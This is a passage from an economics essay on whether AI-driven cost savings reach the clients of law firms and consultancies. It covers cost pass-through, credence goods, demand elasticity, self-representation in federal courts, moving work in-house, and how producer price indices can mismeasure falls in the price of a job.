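where θ measures market power, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a monopoly, and κ depends on the curvature of demand. For a straight line κ is 1, and for a constant elasticity of 2 it is −½. A monopolist therefore passes on 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or half, in one case and 1 ÷ (1 − ½), or double, in the other. Under perfect competition curvature drops out and the answer is one. So it isn't generally true that more competition means more pass-through, although it is true for a straight line.

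κ can't be calculated from invoices, and RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, found little empirical work on the curvature of demand. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that κ tends to be negative for niche products that some buyers value far more than others, and higher, probably positive, for useful products that save every buyer about the same amount. If that is right, a monopolist in specialised advice would pass on more than its saving, while a monopolist in routine filings would pass on less. But routine filings are the work that the most firms can do, so a monopoly there is less likely.

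Pass-through also depends on how many firms get the saving. Suppose four identical firms sell the same service, each decides how much work to take on, and demand is linear. If all four save $6,000 a job, the formula (with θ at ¼) gives a pass-through of 0.8, and the price falls by $4,800. If only one saves $6,000, RBB Economics show that pass-through in this model is a quarter as large, so the price falls by $1,200 and that firm keeps most of the saving. Under perfect competition it would keep all of it, because one small firm can't change the market price. The first firms to use AI well can therefore earn unusually high profits even in a market where clients will later get the whole saving.

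Large clients usually negotiate instead of accepting a posted price. If neither side has an advantage, they might split the $6,000 equally and settle on $37,000, the same price the monopolist charges when demand is a straight line.

### Why clients struggle to claim the saving

All of this assumes that the client knows what it is buying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, analyse credence goods, which are goods and services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. If a mechanic replaces the engine of a car that needed only an adjustment, the car runs and the owner can't tell that the new engine was unnecessary. Sutter (2023) includes legal and financial advisers among the sellers of such goods. A contract that took 70 hours can look the same to the client as one that took 100.

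Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways the seller can exploit this. Overcharging means billing for more than the seller provided, such as 100 hours for 70 hours of work. Overtreatment means providing more than the buyer needs, and undertreatment means providing too little.

Checking the time sheets stops overcharging but can encourage overtreatment. If a client could see from software logs that the job took 70 hours, the firm could spend another 30 researching unlikely risks and bill for them honestly. Only another expert could say whether the research was worth $12,000, and the firm's own lawyers may sincerely believe it was. Under a fixed fee, the extra hours cost the firm money, so it has no reason to add them, though it does have a reason to skimp, for example by not checking the AI's output properly.

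In many repair trades, the chamber of commerce publishes standard times for common jobs so that customers can check their bills. Companies could set similar benchmarks for legal work using their own past invoices. But most of those invoices date from before lawyers used AI, so a bill for 100 hours would look normal even if the job now takes 70. The benchmark becomes useful only after some firms start to bill for the shorter time.

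Clients who use AI tools themselves are harder to persuade to pay for as many hours as before. Thyagarajan (2026) reports in *Law firms should bill fewer hours when AI cuts time* that Amitabh Lal Das, the chief legal officer of Hyundai Motor India, wants firms to bill fewer hours for research and other work that AI speeds up. Das gave the example of a task that takes an associate seven hours and that AI could finish in ten minutes. Das is a lawyer, but a family business that rarely buys legal advice may have nobody who can make that argument.

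Even a client who knows about the saving may not change firms because of it. Zhang and colleagues explain this choice by the value at stake. Suppose a matter is worth $1 million to the client if it goes well, and the client believes an expensive firm has a 96% chance of a good result and a cheaper one 94%. The two-point difference is worth $20,000, so the client will pay up to that much more for the expensive firm, plus something for lawyers who already know the business. If the expensive firm charges $40,000 and the cheaper one $30,000, and AI lets the cheaper firm take off another $6,000, the gap is $16,000 and the client still stays. For a matter worth $100,000, the same two points are worth only $2,000, and the client would probably have left already.

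### How a better rival can raise the premium firm's price

Zhang and his co-authors include this choice in a model of two law firms, one premium and one cheaper, that compete for a fixed amount of work clients have decided to send to outside firms. For each matter, the client decides whether its lawyers may use AI. Allowing AI brings some benefit but also risks errors or leaked information, and the expected loss grows with the value of the matter. If the benefit is $5,000 and the client expects to lose 1% of the matter's value, it allows AI on matters worth up to $500,000. They call matters "flexible" if the client allows AI and "restricted" if the client forbids it.

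The premium firm charges the same price for restricted and flexible jobs, but when it raises that price, it loses flexible jobs faster. In an illustrative example with numbers that don't come from the paper, each job costs the firm $20,000, and each extra $1,000 on the price loses it about 3% of the remaining restricted jobs and 6% of the remaining flexible ones. The firm's best markup over cost would be $30,000 if it sold only restricted work and $15,000 if it sold only flexible work. With 50 jobs of each kind, its best single markup is $20,000, so it charges $40,000.

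Now the rival adopts AI, which makes its service on flexible matters worth about $10,400 more to clients. If the premium firm keeps its price at $40,000, it loses half of its flexible jobs to the rival, leaving it with 50 restricted jobs and 25 flexible ones. Its remaining clients are less sensitive to price on average, so its best price rises to about $42,900. At that price it sells 66 jobs, down from 100.

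The premium firm's profit before overheads falls from $2.0 million to $1.51 million, even though it raised its price. Without the increase it would have earned $1.50 million, so raising the price adds only about $11,000. A firm might well decide that so small a gain isn't worth annoying its remaining clients. The gain would be larger if more of the flexible work left, up to $50,000 for a firm with only restricted matters.

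Zhang and his co-authors prove the result in general, under these assumptions:

- The rival's fee and the total amount of outsourced work don't change.
- The premium firm charges the same price for flexible and restricted matters.
- Clients with restricted matters are less sensitive to price. The model's rule for permitting AI doesn't imply this, and the paper doesn't claim that the clients who pay most are in fact the likeliest to forbid AI.
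- The premium firm's own use of AI stays as it was.
- Demand for each kind of work is exponential, meaning that each extra dollar on the price drives away the same percentage of the jobs that remain.

This result depends heavily on the shape of demand. With exponential demand, each group's best markup stays the same however many clients leave, so only the mix of clients can move the price. With straight-line demand for both groups, the result reverses, and a better rival lowers the premium firm's best price as long as the firm still sells flexible work. The price jumps up only when the firm gives that work up altogether. A better rival can therefore push up a premium firm's price in the model, but the direction in practice depends on a demand curve that nobody has measured for law firms.

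The premium firm can also adopt AI, which works in the opposite direction. AI lowers its cost on flexible matters, so it gains more from winning them and has a reason to charge less. It also makes its service better, which brings back some of the work it lost. Continuing the same example, suppose that AI saves the premium firm $6,000 on each flexible job:

| Who uses AI | Premium firm's best price | Restricted jobs | Flexible jobs |
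|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $40,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the rival | $42,900 | 45 | 21 |
| Both, but the rival keeps its advantage in quality | $39,400 | 51 | 26 |
| Both, with no advantage in quality for either | $35,300 | 59 | 68 |

The cost saving alone cancels the price rise. If the premium firm also catches up in quality, its price falls well below the original $40,000. Restricted clients then benefit too, even though nobody uses AI on their work, but only because the firm charges everyone the same price. A firm that could quote separately for the two kinds of work would cut its price only on the flexible jobs.

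How long the premium firm waits therefore matters, and a firm with mostly restricted work has less reason to hurry. Evidence on adoption loosely fits this. Zhang and his co-authors compared the revenue of 41 large US firms with how well each had integrated AI, as ranked by Chambers Associate, a guide for young lawyers. Firms in the top of four tiers averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, and firms in the bottom tier averaged $1.61 million. The correlation is modest (0.32), and the ranking reflects what associates think of their firms, which may have little to do with hours saved on client work.

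### How average rates rise when no price does

A firm that does quote separately for the two kinds of work can report a rising average rate without raising any price. Suppose it bills 500 hours of restricted work at $900 and 500 hours of flexible work at $500, an average of $700. If it loses 300 of the flexible hours to a cheaper rival, its average rises 12%, to $786, while its revenue falls 21%. This is a composition effect, in which the average price changes because the mix of work sold changes. Even if the firm also cut its flexible rate by 10%, to $450, its average would still be up 10%.

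The same thing can happen within a single job, because AI mostly replaces the cheaper hours. Suppose a job took 100 hours, 50 by partners at $500 an hour and 50 by associates at $300, for a total of $40,000. If AI removes 30 of the associates' hours, the bill falls to $31,000. The average hourly rate rises by 11%, from $400 to $443, though partners and associates still charge the same rates. The client saves 22.5%, which is less than the 30% cut in hours.

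Average rates have been rising at the largest US firms, but Zhang and his co-authors accept that average-rate figures can't separate such changes in the mix of matters and lawyers from higher prices for the same work. Separating them would require tracking the price of the same kind of job over time.

### Will competition hand the savings to clients?

The case for expecting lower prices is that firms can buy similar AI tools, so the saving will spread across the industry, and firms that haven't made it will have to match the prices of those that have. Markets where buyers can compare prices easily do work like this. The consultancy Oxera points to an Office of Fair Trading inquiry into petrol retailing, which found that retailers passed on close to 100% of changes in their costs. But drivers can read the price of petrol from the road and know one station's petrol is about as good as another's.

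Competition can also lower prices when buyers don't know what they need. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a laboratory market with 936 participants. Competition between sellers drove prices down, but it didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for providing too little. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Professionals face liability for negligent work, which makes the result more encouraging for clients. But clients may be less willing to switch than the laboratory buyers were, because their current firm may hold twenty years of their files and a bad choice could lose them a $1 million case.

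The clients with the most to spend are starting to push for lower bills. According to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026), Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have been asking their outside lawyers why faster work hasn't led to smaller bills. Banks like these can send work to many firms or do more of it themselves, and losing one would cost a firm a lot of revenue. Even the Virginia State Bar, which defends a lawyer's right to charge the old flat fee, concedes that the market rate might drop over time as lawyers become more efficient.

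The argument that competition will lower fees is most convincing for routine work on which clients allow AI, because many firms can do that work and a slightly worse result does little harm. The argument is much weaker for a high-stakes lawsuit or merger, where a client would sensibly pay $12,000 more for a slightly better chance of success.

In the premium-firm model, clients' total bill can also fall when the premium firm raises its fee, because some clients save by moving to the rival. In the example where only the rival adopts AI, suppose it charges $30,000 both before and after adopting. Before, the clients with those 100 jobs paid the premium firm $4.0 million. Afterwards, 66 of the jobs stay at $42,900 each and 34 move to the rival, for a total of about $3.85 million. Clients as a group pay 4% less, although those who stayed pay 7% more.

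## If each job gets cheaper, does total revenue fall?

The premium-firm example assumes that clients send out the same 100 jobs whatever the firms charge. But a lower price should bring in work that clients used to put off or never considered buying. If clients buy enough extra work, the profession's revenue rises even though every job costs less. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

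Suppose the firms in a market sell 100 of the $40,000 jobs from the earlier example each year. With 70 hours of work instead of 100 and an unchanged hourly rate, the price falls 30%, to $28,000. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, then

revenue after ÷ revenue before = 0.7^(1 − e)

| Elasticity | Jobs sold | Revenue | Change in revenue | Paid human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | $4.00 million | | 10,000 |
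| 0 | 100 | $2.80 million | −30% | 7,000 |
| 0.5 | 120 | $3.35 million | −16% | 8,370 |
| 1 | 143 | $4.00 million | none | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 171 | $4.78 million | +20% | 11,950 |

Paid hours change by the same percentage as revenue here only because the hourly rate stays the same. If firms cut the price only by what they save in costs, it falls to $34,000 and the rate rises to $486 an hour. With an elasticity of 1, revenue is still $4 million, but the firms need only about 8,240 hours to earn it, so a profession can keep its revenue and still need fewer people. The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to keep all 10,000 hours.

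The result also depends on the shape of the demand curve, because 30% is a large cut. If the curve is a straight line with an elasticity of 1 at the original price, the firms sell 130 jobs at $28,000 instead of 143, and revenue falls 9%.

An elasticity measures how demand responds when the professional's price changes and the client's other options don't. But AI also makes it cheaper for clients to do the work themselves or give it to their own staff, and they may do so even if the professional's price stays the same. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and clients take back a fifth of the 143 jobs. That leaves 114 jobs and revenue of $3.2 million, down 20%. To offset that loss, the elasticity would have to be above 1.6.

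### How much more do clients buy when prices fall?

There are few published estimates of price elasticity for professional services, and the evidence for them is weak. A teaching handout on a Rutgers University website, *Estimated Price Elasticities of Demand for Various Goods and Services*, gives 0.4 for legal services in the short run and 0.6 for physicians. At 0.4, a 30% price cut would bring in 15% more jobs but reduce revenue by 19%. The handout's sources include Houthakker and Taylor's work on American consumer demand from 1929 to 1970, so the legal figure may be more than fifty years old. It also probably describes households rather than companies.

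People usually respond more to a price when they have time to adjust. The same handout lists the price elasticity of demand for gasoline as 0.2 in the short run and 0.7 in the long run. If demand for legal services grew more elastic in the same proportion, its long-run elasticity would be 1.4 and a price cut would raise revenue, but applying gasoline's proportion to legal services is only a guess.

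Household budgets also offer some evidence of a higher elasticity. Legal services fell from 0.435% of the basket behind the US consumer price index in 1987 to 0.245% in December 2016, although their price had risen faster than the basket's (Legal Evolution, 2018). With an elasticity of 0.4, the rising price should have increased their share. Taken alone, the fall implies an elasticity above 1, but households may have bought less legal help for reasons unrelated to price.

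Demand for lawyers changes a lot for reasons other than price, which makes its elasticity hard to estimate. Between 1970 and 1990, lawyers' pay rose 60% relative to other workers', while legal services more than doubled their share of private employment. Reshef and Slattery (2026), in *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation*, attribute the boom mainly to new laws. After the Civil Rights Act of 1991 widened the law on employment discrimination, for example, related lawsuits nearly doubled within five years. An estimate that ignored new laws might suggest that clients buy more when lawyers cost more.

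Researchers also rarely observe what clients pay for a job. Pashigian (1976), in *The Market for Lawyers*, used lawyers' annual earnings in place of their price. He considered this acceptable as long as their working days and the share of revenue spent on operating costs didn't change much, but AI could change both. If a lawyer charges 30% less per job but finishes twice as many, she earns more, and a study based on earnings would show a price increase.

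Anthropic (2025) found that, among businesses that pay for its Claude models by use, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use after allowing for differences between tasks. Without that adjustment, the kinds of task that cost more were also more common. The figure is for software and can't be used to estimate demand for lawyers, but a simple comparison of legal fees could mislead in the same way, because the more expensive matters are probably also the ones clients most want done.

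The law requires public companies to have an annual audit. If all of the Big Four accounting firms cut their fees by 30%, each company would still buy one audit a year, so audit revenue would fall by close to 30%. Gerakos and Syverson (2013), in *Competition in the Audit Market*, estimated public companies' demand for each of the four firms. Such estimates can show how many clients one firm would gain by undercutting the others, but not whether companies would buy more audits if all four cut their fees.

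The same is probably true of other work that clients can't avoid, such as defending a lawsuit or filing a tax return. Revenue is more likely to hold up where clients now go without help, as when a small business signs supplier contracts without showing them to a lawyer.

### People who now buy nothing

Unmet demand comes from people who have a legal or tax problem but buy no help with it, such as someone who gives up a $400 tax refund because an accountant would charge $500 to claim it. Terms.Law's *AI & The Future Demand for Legal Services* quotes a 2022 finding from the Legal Services Corporation, which funds US legal aid, that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. That figure measures need, and lower fees may not turn all of it into paid work, because someone who can't pay a lawyer $5,000 may not be able to pay $3,500 either.

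Zhang and colleagues model the choice between hiring a lawyer, going to court without one, and dropping the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer charges $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 20% of the time and spends $1,000 worth of effort writing the court papers. If the claim is worth less than $5,000, the person is better off dropping it, because a 20% chance of winning is worth less than the effort. Between $5,000 and $10,000, the person does best going to court alone. Above $10,000, the lawyer is worth the fee.

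If a chatbot halves the effort of writing the papers, people with claims worth $2,500 to $11,250 file without a lawyer. Those with claims below $5,000 previously did not file, and those with claims between $5,000 and $10,000 already filed alone, so the lawyer loses only the clients with claims between $10,000 and $11,250.

Now suppose the lawyer also uses AI and cuts the fee by 30%, to $3,500. The lawyer gets more clients than before, because everyone with a claim above $7,500 now hires the lawyer, but none of them are people who used to do nothing. Someone with a $3,000 claim would hire the lawyer only if the fee fell to $1,700. Cheaper legal work can therefore meet a lot of unmet demand without bringing lawyers much revenue, because many of the people who used to do nothing will get help from the software.

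### Going to court without a lawyer

In US federal courts, the share of civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer ranged from 9.5% to 12.1% between fiscal 2005 and fiscal 2022, excluding prisoner petitions. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, which ended ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025.

Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoner petitions in the same 89 federal districts. A new filing fee, a backlog or a change in how clerks record cases would affect both groups in a district, but prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. The study takes the change in the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases since fiscal 2022 and subtracts the change among prisoners. On this measure, self-representation was up 0.3 percentage points in fiscal 2023, 1.5 points in 2024 and 6.6 points in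 2025. The gap between the two groups was already narrowing, because the prisoners' share was falling by about 0.2 points a year. Removing that trend reduces the 2025 rise to 5.7 points.

The result stays between 6.3 and 6.9 points when any one district is dropped. The 89 districts exclude four in US territories and the Northern District of Florida, where several hundred thousand short complaints over 3M earplugs far outnumbered the ordinary cases.

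Prisoners are an imperfect comparison group because about nine in ten already file without a lawyer, which leaves that share little room to rise. This is less of a worry because the study also found a clear increase when it compared odds instead of percentage points. The odds that a non-prisoner case involved someone without a lawyer rose by about 70% relative to prisoner petitions.

The increase was largest in suits where the plaintiff has to write out a complaint:

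| Type of federal suit | Plaintiffs without a lawyer, average for fiscal 2010–2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other claims under federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
| Labour | 2.9% | 4.4% |
| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security | 6.4% | 4.0% |

The law caps the fees of the representatives who handle most social security appeals, so people had less reason to represent themselves. Filings did not rise in California's small-claims courts, where the form is one page and lawyers may not appear. Both facts fit the idea that cheaper drafting caused the increase elsewhere.

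There is also direct evidence that plaintiffs use AI. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints and found that the share with AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise in self-representation, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time.

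Lawyers' revenue depends more on whether the new self-represented plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Most of them probably would not have. In the 89 districts, cases involving someone without a lawyer grew from 22,234 in fiscal 2022 to 41,377 in fiscal 2025, but cases with lawyers on both sides also grew, from 169,308 to 205,232. That second increase depends on the starting year, since there were 3% fewer cases with lawyers in 2025 than in 2019.

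*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 2,271 more cases a quarter than before, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. If the number of cases filed with lawyers would otherwise have stayed level, plaintiffs who would have hired lawyers account for at most 45% of the added self-represented cases. The true share is probably lower, because the decline in cases with lawyers began before ChatGPT in one of the two categories that Cohen-Sasson studied most closely.

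Some of these people may come back to lawyers if they lose. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than others, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% versus 53.6%). Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers a more hopeful view, citing Shah and Levy's data as tentative evidence that AI helps people get to court without a lawyer, and perhaps even win.

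### Household spending on lawyers

American households haven't cut back on paid legal help. Their spending, adjusted for changes in legal prices, fell by about 0.3% a year from 2010 to 2019. In 2025 it was 12.1% above that trend, according to Zhang and colleagues. Spending was already 8.7% above the trend in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain most of the gap.

Lawyers may also have lost clients to AI without a visible drop in the spending figures, because federal lawsuits are too small a part of the total. There were 19,143 more self-represented federal cases in fiscal 2025 than in 2022. Even if each of those people would otherwise have paid a lawyer $10,000, lawyers would have lost $191 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $112 billion that households spent. Wills, divorces and house purchases rarely involve a federal court, and Shah and Levy note that state and local courts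 handle over 90% of civil litigation. A similar move to self-representation there could cost lawyers much more, but the federal data can't show whether it is happening.

We also can't estimate a price elasticity from the spending figures. Lawyers' rates were rising while households bought more legal services, so something other than price must have increased demand.

### Will companies move the work in-house?

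The economist Luis Garicano expects AI to move work from specialists to their clients. Zhang and colleagues summarise his *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization* (2026) as arguing that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage over the companies that hire them. In slides published by the Bank of Spain, Garicano (2025) describes the older arrangement, in which ordinary workers handle routine cases and pass the exceptions to experts, whose time is scarce.

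AI could remove the specialist's advantage by making knowledge cheaper. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year to learn customs law and keep up with it. That comes to $250 per dispute for a specialist who handles 200 a year, but $25,000 per dispute for a company that has two. The company hires the specialist, even if explaining its business takes $3,000 worth of staff time per dispute. If AI cuts the cost of the knowledge by 90%, the specialist's cost falls to $25 per dispute and the company's to $2,500. Hiring the specialist now saves $2,475 per dispute, which is less than the $3,000 it costs to explain the business, so the company does the work itself.

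This assumes that the company's staff can do the work as well as the specialist once they have AI. It also leaves out what the specialist charges for everything besides knowledge, and AI may reduce that too. Zhang and colleagues include both sides in a simple rule. A company should bring a type of work in-house if it has at least this many jobs a year:

fixed yearly cost of doing it in-house ÷ (outside price per job − in-house cost per job)

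Suppose a company pays a law firm $4,000 to review each supplier contract. Its own staff could do it for $1,500 a contract, plus $250,000 a year for supervision and systems, so in-house review breaks even at 100 contracts a year. If AI lowers the in-house costs to $1,000 a contract and $200,000 a year, the break-even point falls to about 67 contracts. But if the law firm also cuts its price by 30%, to $2,800, the break-even point rises to about 111. A company with 105 contracts a year that used to review them itself would then save money by sending them to the law firm.

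American lawyers moved in-house mostly before generative AI. In census data, the share of private-sector employed lawyers who worked outside the legal-services industry rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, and was 29.0% in 2024. These figures exclude partners and the self-employed. One cause was the 2008 financial crisis, when businesses that couldn't get credit bought less outside legal help and relied more on their own lawyers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

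The 29.0% figure is about three points below what the trend of the 2010s would have predicted, but about two points above what the flatter trend of 2016 to 2022 would have. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether in-house legal employment grew faster in industries where more businesses use AI, and found no sign that it did.

Employment figures are an imperfect test of Garicano's argument, though, because they measure the number of lawyers rather than the amount of work they do. If AI cuts the hours per contract by 30%, a legal department of ten can handle 43% more contracts without hiring anyone. The data also end in 2024, before most of the recent improvement in legal AI.

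Companies' spending on outside lawyers is a better test. After adjusting for changes in legal prices, law firms' revenue from business customers was 0.1% below its earlier trend in 2023, 2.0% above it in 2024 and 5.5% above it in 2025. If companies are doing more routine work in-house, they are buying enough other legal work from law firms to more than replace it.

Some work may also be hard to separate from a specialist's other work. A talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance cites research by Garicano and colleagues on jobs that bundle several tasks. When a task is self-contained and easy to check, its price can collapse once AI does it well. But besides reading scans, a radiologist talks to patients, advises surgeons and decides the hard cases. Radiology remains among the highest-paid specialties and is hiring at record levels. Similarly, a company can bring a standard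 confidentiality agreement in-house more easily than one part of a merger, where the tax advice affects the contract and both may change overnight.

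## Would official price statistics show a fall?

Zhang and colleagues adjusted spending on lawyers for changes in legal prices, so their figures depend on the price index. Suppose the index shows prices rising 5% in a year when the average job became 10% cheaper. If spending also rose 5%, the adjusted figure would show no growth, although clients had bought about 17% more jobs.

A producer price index is an official measure of the prices that domestic sellers receive. For steel bolts, statisticians can ask the same manufacturers every month what they charged for the same bolt. But lawsuits and consulting projects differ from one to the next, so statisticians have to hold something else constant, and their choice largely determines whether the index can show a fall caused by AI.

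### Pricing a job that never repeats

Some professional work is standardized enough to price like a manufactured good. If a firm charges a fixed fee of $1,200 for a simple will, it can report that fee each month, and the index will reflect any cut. For larger jobs, statisticians can take a real contract from the firm's files and ask what the firm would charge for the same work today, a method called model pricing. The easiest method is to collect the firm's hourly charge-out rates for each grade of staff, and many statistical offices do this for lawyers and accountants.

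The *Eurostat-OECD Methodological Guide for Developing Producer Price Indices for Services*, the standard handbook, warns that prices based on time leave out changes in productivity. Papers from the Voorburg Group, a forum for national statisticians who measure services, make the same criticism.

The 100-hour job shows how large the problem would be if AI cut the work to 70 hours and competition forced the firm to pass its whole cost saving on to the client.

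| What the statistician follows | Before | After | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee for the job | $40,000 | $34,000 | −15% |
| Model contract, hours updated to 70 | $40,000 | $34,000 | −15% |
| Model contract, hours left at 100 | $40,000 | $48,571 | +21% |
| Hourly rate | $400 | $486 | +21% |

The client pays 15% less, but two of the four methods record 21% inflation. The gap depends only on the hours:

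recorded price ratio ÷ true price ratio = hours before ÷ hours after

For this job, the ratio is 100 ÷ 70, or 1.43, whatever happens to the rate. A smaller saving in hours can also make a rate index rise while the price of a job falls. Rates at the average US law firm rose 7.3% in 2025. If AI had cut the hours in the firm's jobs by 10% that year, the price of a job would have fallen 3.4%.

The same error can hide the productivity gain. If firms sell the same number of these jobs as before, their revenue falls 15%. Dividing that revenue by a price index that has risen 21% makes their output appear to fall 30%. Their staff also work 30% fewer hours, so measured output per hour doesn't change, even though each hour now produces 43% more finished work.

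Some firms have set their rates on a principle that would produce this error. Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025) describes what they came to believe: "Deliver more value per hour and you can charge more per hour." Suppose an associate with AI does in one hour what used to take two, and the firm raises the hourly rate from $400 to $600. Although the client pays $600 for work that used to cost $800, an index of hourly rates rises 50%.

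A rate index can avoid the composition effect if the statistician tracks each grade of staff separately and keeps the weights fixed. For the job in which AI removed only associates' hours, this index would show no change instead of an 11% rise, even though the client's bill fell by 22.5%.

### A consulting contract in the US index

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses model pricing for most management consulting. One of its worked examples has a partner, associates, juniors and support staff on a single contract. The last two columns show what happens if AI halves the associates' and juniors' hours.

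| | Rate | Hours | Charge | Hours with AI | Charge with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | $200 | 10 | $2,000 | 10 | $2,000 |
| Associate | $125 | 50 | $6,250 | 25 | $3,125 |
| Junior | $75 | 80 | $6,000 | 40 | $3,000 |
| Support | $20 | 10 | $200 | 10 | $200 |
| Total at full rates | | 150 | $14,450 | 85 | $8,325 |
| At a realisation rate of 65% | | | $9,392.50 | | $5,411.25 |
| Expenses | | | $3,150 | | $3,150 |
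| Price | | | $12,542.50 | | $8,561.25 |

The price falls by about 32%. That is less than the 43% cut in hours, mainly because the expenses stay the same.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2007 fact sheet *New Producer Price Indexes for Management Consulting Services*, firms update their rates, realisation rate and expenses each month but normally keep the hours in the model constant. If the service comes to need a different number of hours, the Bureau changes the model and counts the result as a price change. The index can therefore record the whole 32% fall if the firm reports the new hours, but will record none of it if the firm leaves them at 150.

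A firm might leave the hours unchanged because they are harder to update than the rates. Whoever fills in the form can copy this year's rates from the price list, but estimating how long a three-year-old project would take with today's software means asking the consultants who worked on it. They may not know either, since they have never done that exact project with AI.

The index would still be wrong if only a few firms updated their hours. Suppose every firm in the sample has this contract, halves the same hours and raises its rates by 5%. The true price falls 29.6%, to about $8,832, but a firm that doesn't update its hours reports a rise of 3.7%. If only one firm in ten updates its hours, the index rises by 0.4%.

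The realisation rate won't show the drop in hours, because it stays at 65% if a firm works half the hours and bills for half the hours. On a fixed-price contract, using it can make the error worse. If the client still pays $12,542.50 and the staff work 85 hours, the realisation rate rises to 113%. A firm that combined this new rate with the old 150 hours would report a price of about $19,450, a 55% increase, even though the price hadn't changed. Respondents are supposed to report what the firm would earn on the original contract, so a careful respondent wouldn't do this.

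Model pricing would work much the same way for law and accounting, and it would have the same weakness, because an audit firm would have to estimate how many junior hours last year's audit would take now. Flat-fee work, such as a standard house purchase or a simple tax return, avoids the problem because nobody has to estimate hours. So does executive search, where firms usually charge a percentage of the new executive's first-year pay. If AI halves a recruiter's work and the percentage stays the same, the index correctly shows no fall.

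### What the indices can pick up

Official indices can reflect firms holding back their rates or offering bigger discounts. The US index for legal services rose more slowly between 2009 and 2018 than between 2002 and 2008, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics linked partly to weak demand after the financial crisis. Weak demand affects rates and discounts, which respondents update regularly, whereas AI mostly affects the number of hours.

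Recent movements in the consulting index suggest that respondents are mainly updating their hourly rates, not the hours a job takes. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*, management consulting prices rose 2.8% between December 2025 and January 2026, then only 0.6% over the next three months. The Bureau also recorded a 4.7% rise in legal services prices in January. We would expect this pattern if firms introduce new rates at New Year. But respondents may still be accounting for changes in hours, since the figures would look similar if AI had saved little time on the contracts in the sample.

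A large fall is possible too. A Bureau of Labor Statistics index for management and technical consulting dropped 9.3% in August 2026, from 132.2 to 119.9, and was the same to three decimal places in September. A change in the sample or in a few large firms' prices seems a more likely cause than AI, although the cause can't be determined from the published series. If AI were the cause and each firm that updated its hours reported a 32% fall, as in the example, firms with about 29% of the index's weight would have had to update their hours in the same month.

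### Savings that a perfect index would miss

Even if every firm reported its hours correctly, a producer price index would not count what clients save by switching firms. In the example where only the premium law firm's rival adopted AI, an index that tracks each firm's own price would rise, even though the clients' total bill fell 4%. Whether this saving counts as a fall in price depends on whether the two firms' work is equally good, which statisticians can't tell from the invoices.

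Work that clients take in-house disappears from the index, because there is no longer a seller to report a price. In the supplier-contract example, if the law firm kept its old price, a company with 100 contracts a year would save $100,000 a year by reviewing them itself with AI, but the index would not show that saving.

Outcome-based pricing causes a different problem, because the Bureau asks consulting firms to report success fees as if they had met the target. Suppose a firm replaces a $40,000 bill with a $60,000 fee that it earns half the time. If the Bureau treats this as the same service, the change enters the index as a 50% price increase, even though the client's average payment falls to $30,000.

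Changes in quality can also make price statistics misleading. Suppose AI cuts a 100-hour job to 70 hours, but the team spends half of the saved time on more thorough work and bills for 85 hours. An index that holds the service constant should count only the 70 hours needed for the original job. If a firm instead keeps its fixed fee but checks the work less carefully, the true price has risen, but the firm's report would not show the increase.

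Official indices are a good guide to hourly rates and a reasonable one to flat fees. A fall in an index is worth investigating, but an index can rise even while jobs get much cheaper, so a rise can't settle whether AI has reduced what clients pay.

### Data that would answer the question

Invoices would be the best evidence, because they record both hours and money. The analytics company Wolters Kluwer's LegalVIEW database contains more than $230 billion of legal invoices from its medium-sized and large clients. ComplexDiscovery's *One Benchmark, Three Directions* describes the company's rates report as vendor research and notes that it dates work by when lawyers did it rather than when they billed it. That helps with timing, but the report measures hourly rates, so it would show the 70-hour job at $486 an hour as a 21% increase.

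An analyst could use the same invoices to calculate a price for each job by adding up every bill on a matter. That price could then be compared with those of matters from before AI that involved the same kind of work, of about the same size, for the same client and, where possible, with the same outcome. This would be easy for trademark filings but harder for lawsuits, which can differ in cost by a factor of ten for reasons unrelated to AI. Because the full price of a case isn't known until it ends, an analyst who used only finished cases would have too many short, cheap ones among the recent matters and might mistake that for a fall in price.

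Competitive bids avoid some of this. When a city asks engineering firms to bid on a bridge inspection, they all price the same work. If the city buys the same inspection again two years later on the same terms, the change in the winning bid is close to a true price change. But the final bill can still be higher than the bid, and a bid that quotes only day rates has the same weakness as a rate index.

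Audit fees are another good source, since US public companies have to disclose each year what they pay their auditors. Few large professional jobs are as similar from year to year as the audit of the same company, although an analyst would need to allow for acquisitions and growth.

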